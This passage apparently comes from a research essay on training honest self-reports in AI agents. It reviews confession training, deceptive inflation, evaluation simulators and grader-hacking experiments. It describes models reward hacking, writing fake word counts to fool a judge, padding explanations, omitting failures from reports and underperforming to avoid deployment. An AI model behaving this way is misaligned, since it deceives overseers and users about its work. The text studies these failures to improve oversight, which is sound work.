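In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak judge that graded both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the sentence had 12 words. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of the wrong counts, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. In one confession, it mentioned its own annotations and concluded that the sentences didn't have the required lengths.

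In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with code that only seems to work, so it earns the most by cheating. In the confession, it could deny having cheated and perhaps fool the judge half of the time again. But if it shows exactly how it cheated, and the judge accepts that admission more than half of the time, honesty earns more. Honesty can therefore earn more even when the judge is easy to fool, as long as an honest confession convinces the judge more often than a false one.

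They expect honest confessions to have this advantage because a model that cheated on purpose already has the evidence. The judge then only has to verify one specific fault, which is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

This argument works best when the model must either admit or deny a particular failure. Suppose instead that the agent in the running example confesses to the three failing tests but leaves out the migration. The judge can easily verify the admission, but it would have to search the trajectory to notice the omission, and graders do that badly. A partial confession might then earn nearly as much as a complete one. The list of objectives gives some protection here, because the user asked for the migration and it should therefore have an entry, but an accidental deletion would not have one. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that a model may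 confess honestly to what developers ask about but not to what they didn't know to ask.

### What did the training teach?

Confessions can become more accurate without the model becoming more honest. The training may have taught the model to check its answers more carefully, or to state its doubts more firmly. Both are useful, but they give little reason to expect the model to tell the truth when a lie would benefit it.

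A comparison of confessions before and after a newer training run is consistent with this less ambitious explanation. Barak and colleagues had a judge classify each confession by whether the model blamed a specific bad behaviour for a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, ignored it or denied it. When the model hadn't misbehaved, its confessions were mostly right even without training. When it had misbehaved, the main change was that the trained model more often admitted a failed objective instead of saying it was unsure. A model that had only become more thorough would change in the same way.

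The evaluations also pressure the model to misbehave in its answers, but not to lie about it afterwards. A stronger test would start with a model that denies its misbehaviour when asked, and measure whether confession training changes that. The word-count experiment would be more informative with a control run that used the same weak judge but gave no reward for confessions. If confessions improved there too, the cause may be the model's growing familiarity with its own trick rather than the reward.

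Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which gave the model a motive to underperform by stating that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. A reader of a similar admission by an agent would learn that the work was wrong, but not that the agent could have done better.

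It is also unclear how much the separate output contributes, because a developer might get some of the same benefit by training ordinary answers to be honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes another way to train honest self-reports, summarises two related results. Models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Anthropic separately found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat can improve its self-reports.

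### Does a confession repair the report the user reads?

OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In the file review above, the agent's best policy is to claim full coverage in the brief, collect the 10 points and then confess. The confession doesn't help a user who sees only the brief. In the word-count experiment, too, the model's confessions improved while it learned to cheat in its answers.

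A developer could show users the confession beside the report, or have a model rewrite the report to agree with it. Both would help readers, provided the results don't affect later training. If users give lower ratings to work with a long confession, and the developer trains on those ratings, training will again penalize admissions.

The developer could also reduce the task reward when a confession contradicts the report. To protect the confession, the training algorithm could apply this penalty only to the tokens before the confession and score the confession for honesty alone. But reports would then earn more whenever the agent had nothing to confess, which it could achieve by reporting accurately or by skipping the check that would have revealed the failure. OpenAI avoids this problem by never letting a confession affect the main reward, and nobody appears to have tested the penalty on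 agents' reports.

Training a model to write honest confessions might also make its reports more honest, because the same model writes both. The published results don't measure this. The method in *Split Personality Training* rules out this effect by training the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays inactive while the main model works. Training the adapter therefore can't make the model worse at its tasks or its reports more honest.

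Confessions are probably safest to use on runs kept out of training. A developer could compare each confession with the report on the same run to estimate how often reports omit failures that the agent knew about. This would supplement reading the model's reasoning. In preliminary tests by Barak and colleagues, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests concerned whether a hint had influenced the model, and confessions are better suited to revealing wrongdoing.

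### Graders who see only part of the work

The task grader in the file review rewards the brief because it can't see the work behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for models trained on human comparisons between attempts. The evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. Training then favours attempts according to their apparent value:

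apparent value = average true value of the possible attempts, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is given the observations

For example, suppose a successful migration is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and the evaluator believes that silence about the migration means success 80% of the time. Silence then has an apparent value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent whose migration failed gains 1.6 in apparent value by staying silent instead of admitting the failure. An agent whose migration succeeded also gains by attaching a long proof, even if the time the user spends reading it reduces the value by 0.3. The apparent value rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while the true value falls from 1 to 0.7.

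Lang and colleagues call the silence about the failure deceptive inflation, because it makes the evaluator overrate the work more and raises the learned reward. They call the needless proof overjustification, because it makes the evaluator underrate the work less but lowers the work's true value. They compare two policies, one that maximizes apparent value but not true value and one that maximizes true value but not apparent value. If each attempt fully determines what the evaluator sees, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

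Making the evaluator more suspicious shifts the balance between the two problems but solves neither. If the evaluator believes that silence means success only 20% of the time, an agent gains only 0.4 by hiding a failure. But an agent that succeeded can gain by attaching any proof that burdens the user by less than 1.6, so its reports may become very long. In one of Lang and colleagues' simulations, an agent that could keep an error out of the log learned to do it when the evaluator was too trusting.

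Their theory doesn't cover reports, because in it the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the environment and not on what the agent says about it. A report gives the agent another way to influence the evaluator's belief, so the problem may well be worse when the agent writes one.

Training can correct for the evaluator's limited view if the developer knows how the evaluator interprets each observation. In four small simulated cases, this correction produced the best policy in three, whereas ordinary training failed in all four. The correction failed in the fourth because the comparisons didn't contain enough information. When two outcomes always look alike, feedback can reveal only an average of their values. Lang and colleagues suggest adding some expensive evaluations based on the full record, or asking the model about what the evaluator can't see, for example by requesting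 a confession.

### Random and predictable mistakes

Asking the model helps only if training leads it to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an honest agent, which reports what it thinks is most likely true, from an evaluation simulator, which reports what it expects the grader to believe. Whether the simulator gets more reward than the honest agent depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes.

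Suppose a grader judges whether each run succeeded and gives the agent a score of 1 when the agent's answer matches its verdict. The grader is wrong on 10% of runs. If those runs are random, an agent that knows the truth does best by reporting it, and scores 0.9 on average. Now suppose the grader is instead wrong on every run in which the agent tested only part of its change, and that these runs make up the whole 10%. An honest agent still averages 0.9, but an agent that has learned the pattern can average 1 by giving the grader's wrong answer on those runs.

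Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the grader's verdict. They prove that if a grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also remark, without proving it, that the agent may still have an incentive to be honest if the grader's mistakes are random.

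In the yes-or-no example, honesty remains the agent's best policy as long as the grader is right more than half the time on every kind of run the agent can recognise. An overall error rate can therefore be misleading. A grader that is wrong on 10% of all runs might be wrong on 60% of file reviews, and the agent would learn to misreport those.

The grader must be even more accurate when payoffs are unequal. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent gets the same reward for any answer the grader agrees with. With the earlier example payoffs and no penalty, the agent stops benefiting from a known lie only when the grader catches more than 80% of false claims.

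A perfect grader during training doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the grader would make mistakes only on tasks outside the training set, the honest agent and the simulator earn the same reward during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce either one. For example, a developer might train an agent on short tasks that the grader can check completely, then assign it 200-file reviews. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. It also assumes that the training method isn't biased toward either agent, which may be false in practice.

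The word-count experiment looks like an exception, because the judge made predictable mistakes and the confessions still became accurate. One likely reason is that a confession can change the judge's mind by pointing to the sentence with the wrong count, whereas the first theorem assumes the agent's answer doesn't affect what the grader believes about the truth. This again favours honesty about a failure the confession mentions, but doesn't alert the judge to one it leaves out.

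### Seven ways to weaken a grader

These theories describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but they don't describe what a model learns in a limited number of training steps. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models against flawed graders in a setting where a program can calculate the true score exactly. Each model explains why an access rule allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the tool, the user's role or the destination. The program works out which of the ten features mattered, and an explanation scores well if it cites those features and no others.

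They weakened the grader in seven ways. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each grader. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where a row has two scores, they come from separate runs.

| What the grader does | Selection error | True score after training |
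|---|---|---|
| Calculates the exact score (control) | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall only, ignoring needless features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
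| Misreads each feature at random, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the language model's selection error on a different set of explanations, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

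The model learned to pad its explanations when the grader checked only recall or whether the cited features were sufficient. In the second of the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. On held-out cases, the recall-only grader gave the model trained with it a score of 0.974, while the true score was 0.692. A grader that rewards an agent for covering a list of failures, without penalising unnecessary entries, would be similar.

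A combined score can hide such padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model from a sufficiency run still cited nearly every feature. Even so, it had the highest combined precision and recall score of the models they compared, because the measure favoured long lists on those policies.

Checking only the decision caused a different problem. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the attempts in each group earned equal rewards and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Such a reward may do little direct harm, but it does not train the model to write better explanations.

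With 15% random noise in the grader, the true score fell about as far as it did with the recall-only grader. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations, so the signal was very weak. This is consistent with Friedl and colleagues' remark, because honesty can remain the best policy even when noise keeps the model from learning it. Noise is easier for a developer to notice than errors that encourage padding, because the grader with 15% noise gave its models low scores by the end of training (0.515 and 0.346), while the graders that encouraged padding gave nearly perfect ones.

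The outdated policy also gave scores well below the true ones, but training with those scores worked about as well as training with the exact ones. The outdated policy still ranked most explanations correctly, and the algorithm learns from comparisons within a group. For reports, a uniformly harsh grader may likewise do less damage than one that sometimes scores the worse report higher.

Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that graders which overrate explanations do 2.3 times as much damage as those which underrate them, given the same selection error and share of steps with a learning signal. This ratio is uncertain, and in a second implementation it was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Training with the sufficiency check did damage in all ten repeat runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, and several results come from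 one run. The evidence for the padding is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much damage it does.

They advise developers to prefer a grader that underrates explanations if some bias is unavoidable. That advice is less safe for agents' reports. If a grader often penalizes an agent's accurate success claims, the agent can learn to avoid penalties by claiming less than it achieved, which a model explaining an access decision can't do.

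Their advice to audit a grader before training applies more directly. A developer could write several reports on one run with known failures, including one that is candid, one that omits a failure and one that buries it in trivial details. The selection error would be the share of pairs in which the grader picks the worse report. Fox and colleagues' ordinary graders had selection errors of about 0.37 or more on omissions from clinical notes. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but in the access-rule experiment, training with a grader whose selection error was 0.13 was enough to produce padding. A grader that judges confessions needs the same audit, with test cases that include confessions admitting one failure and omitting another.
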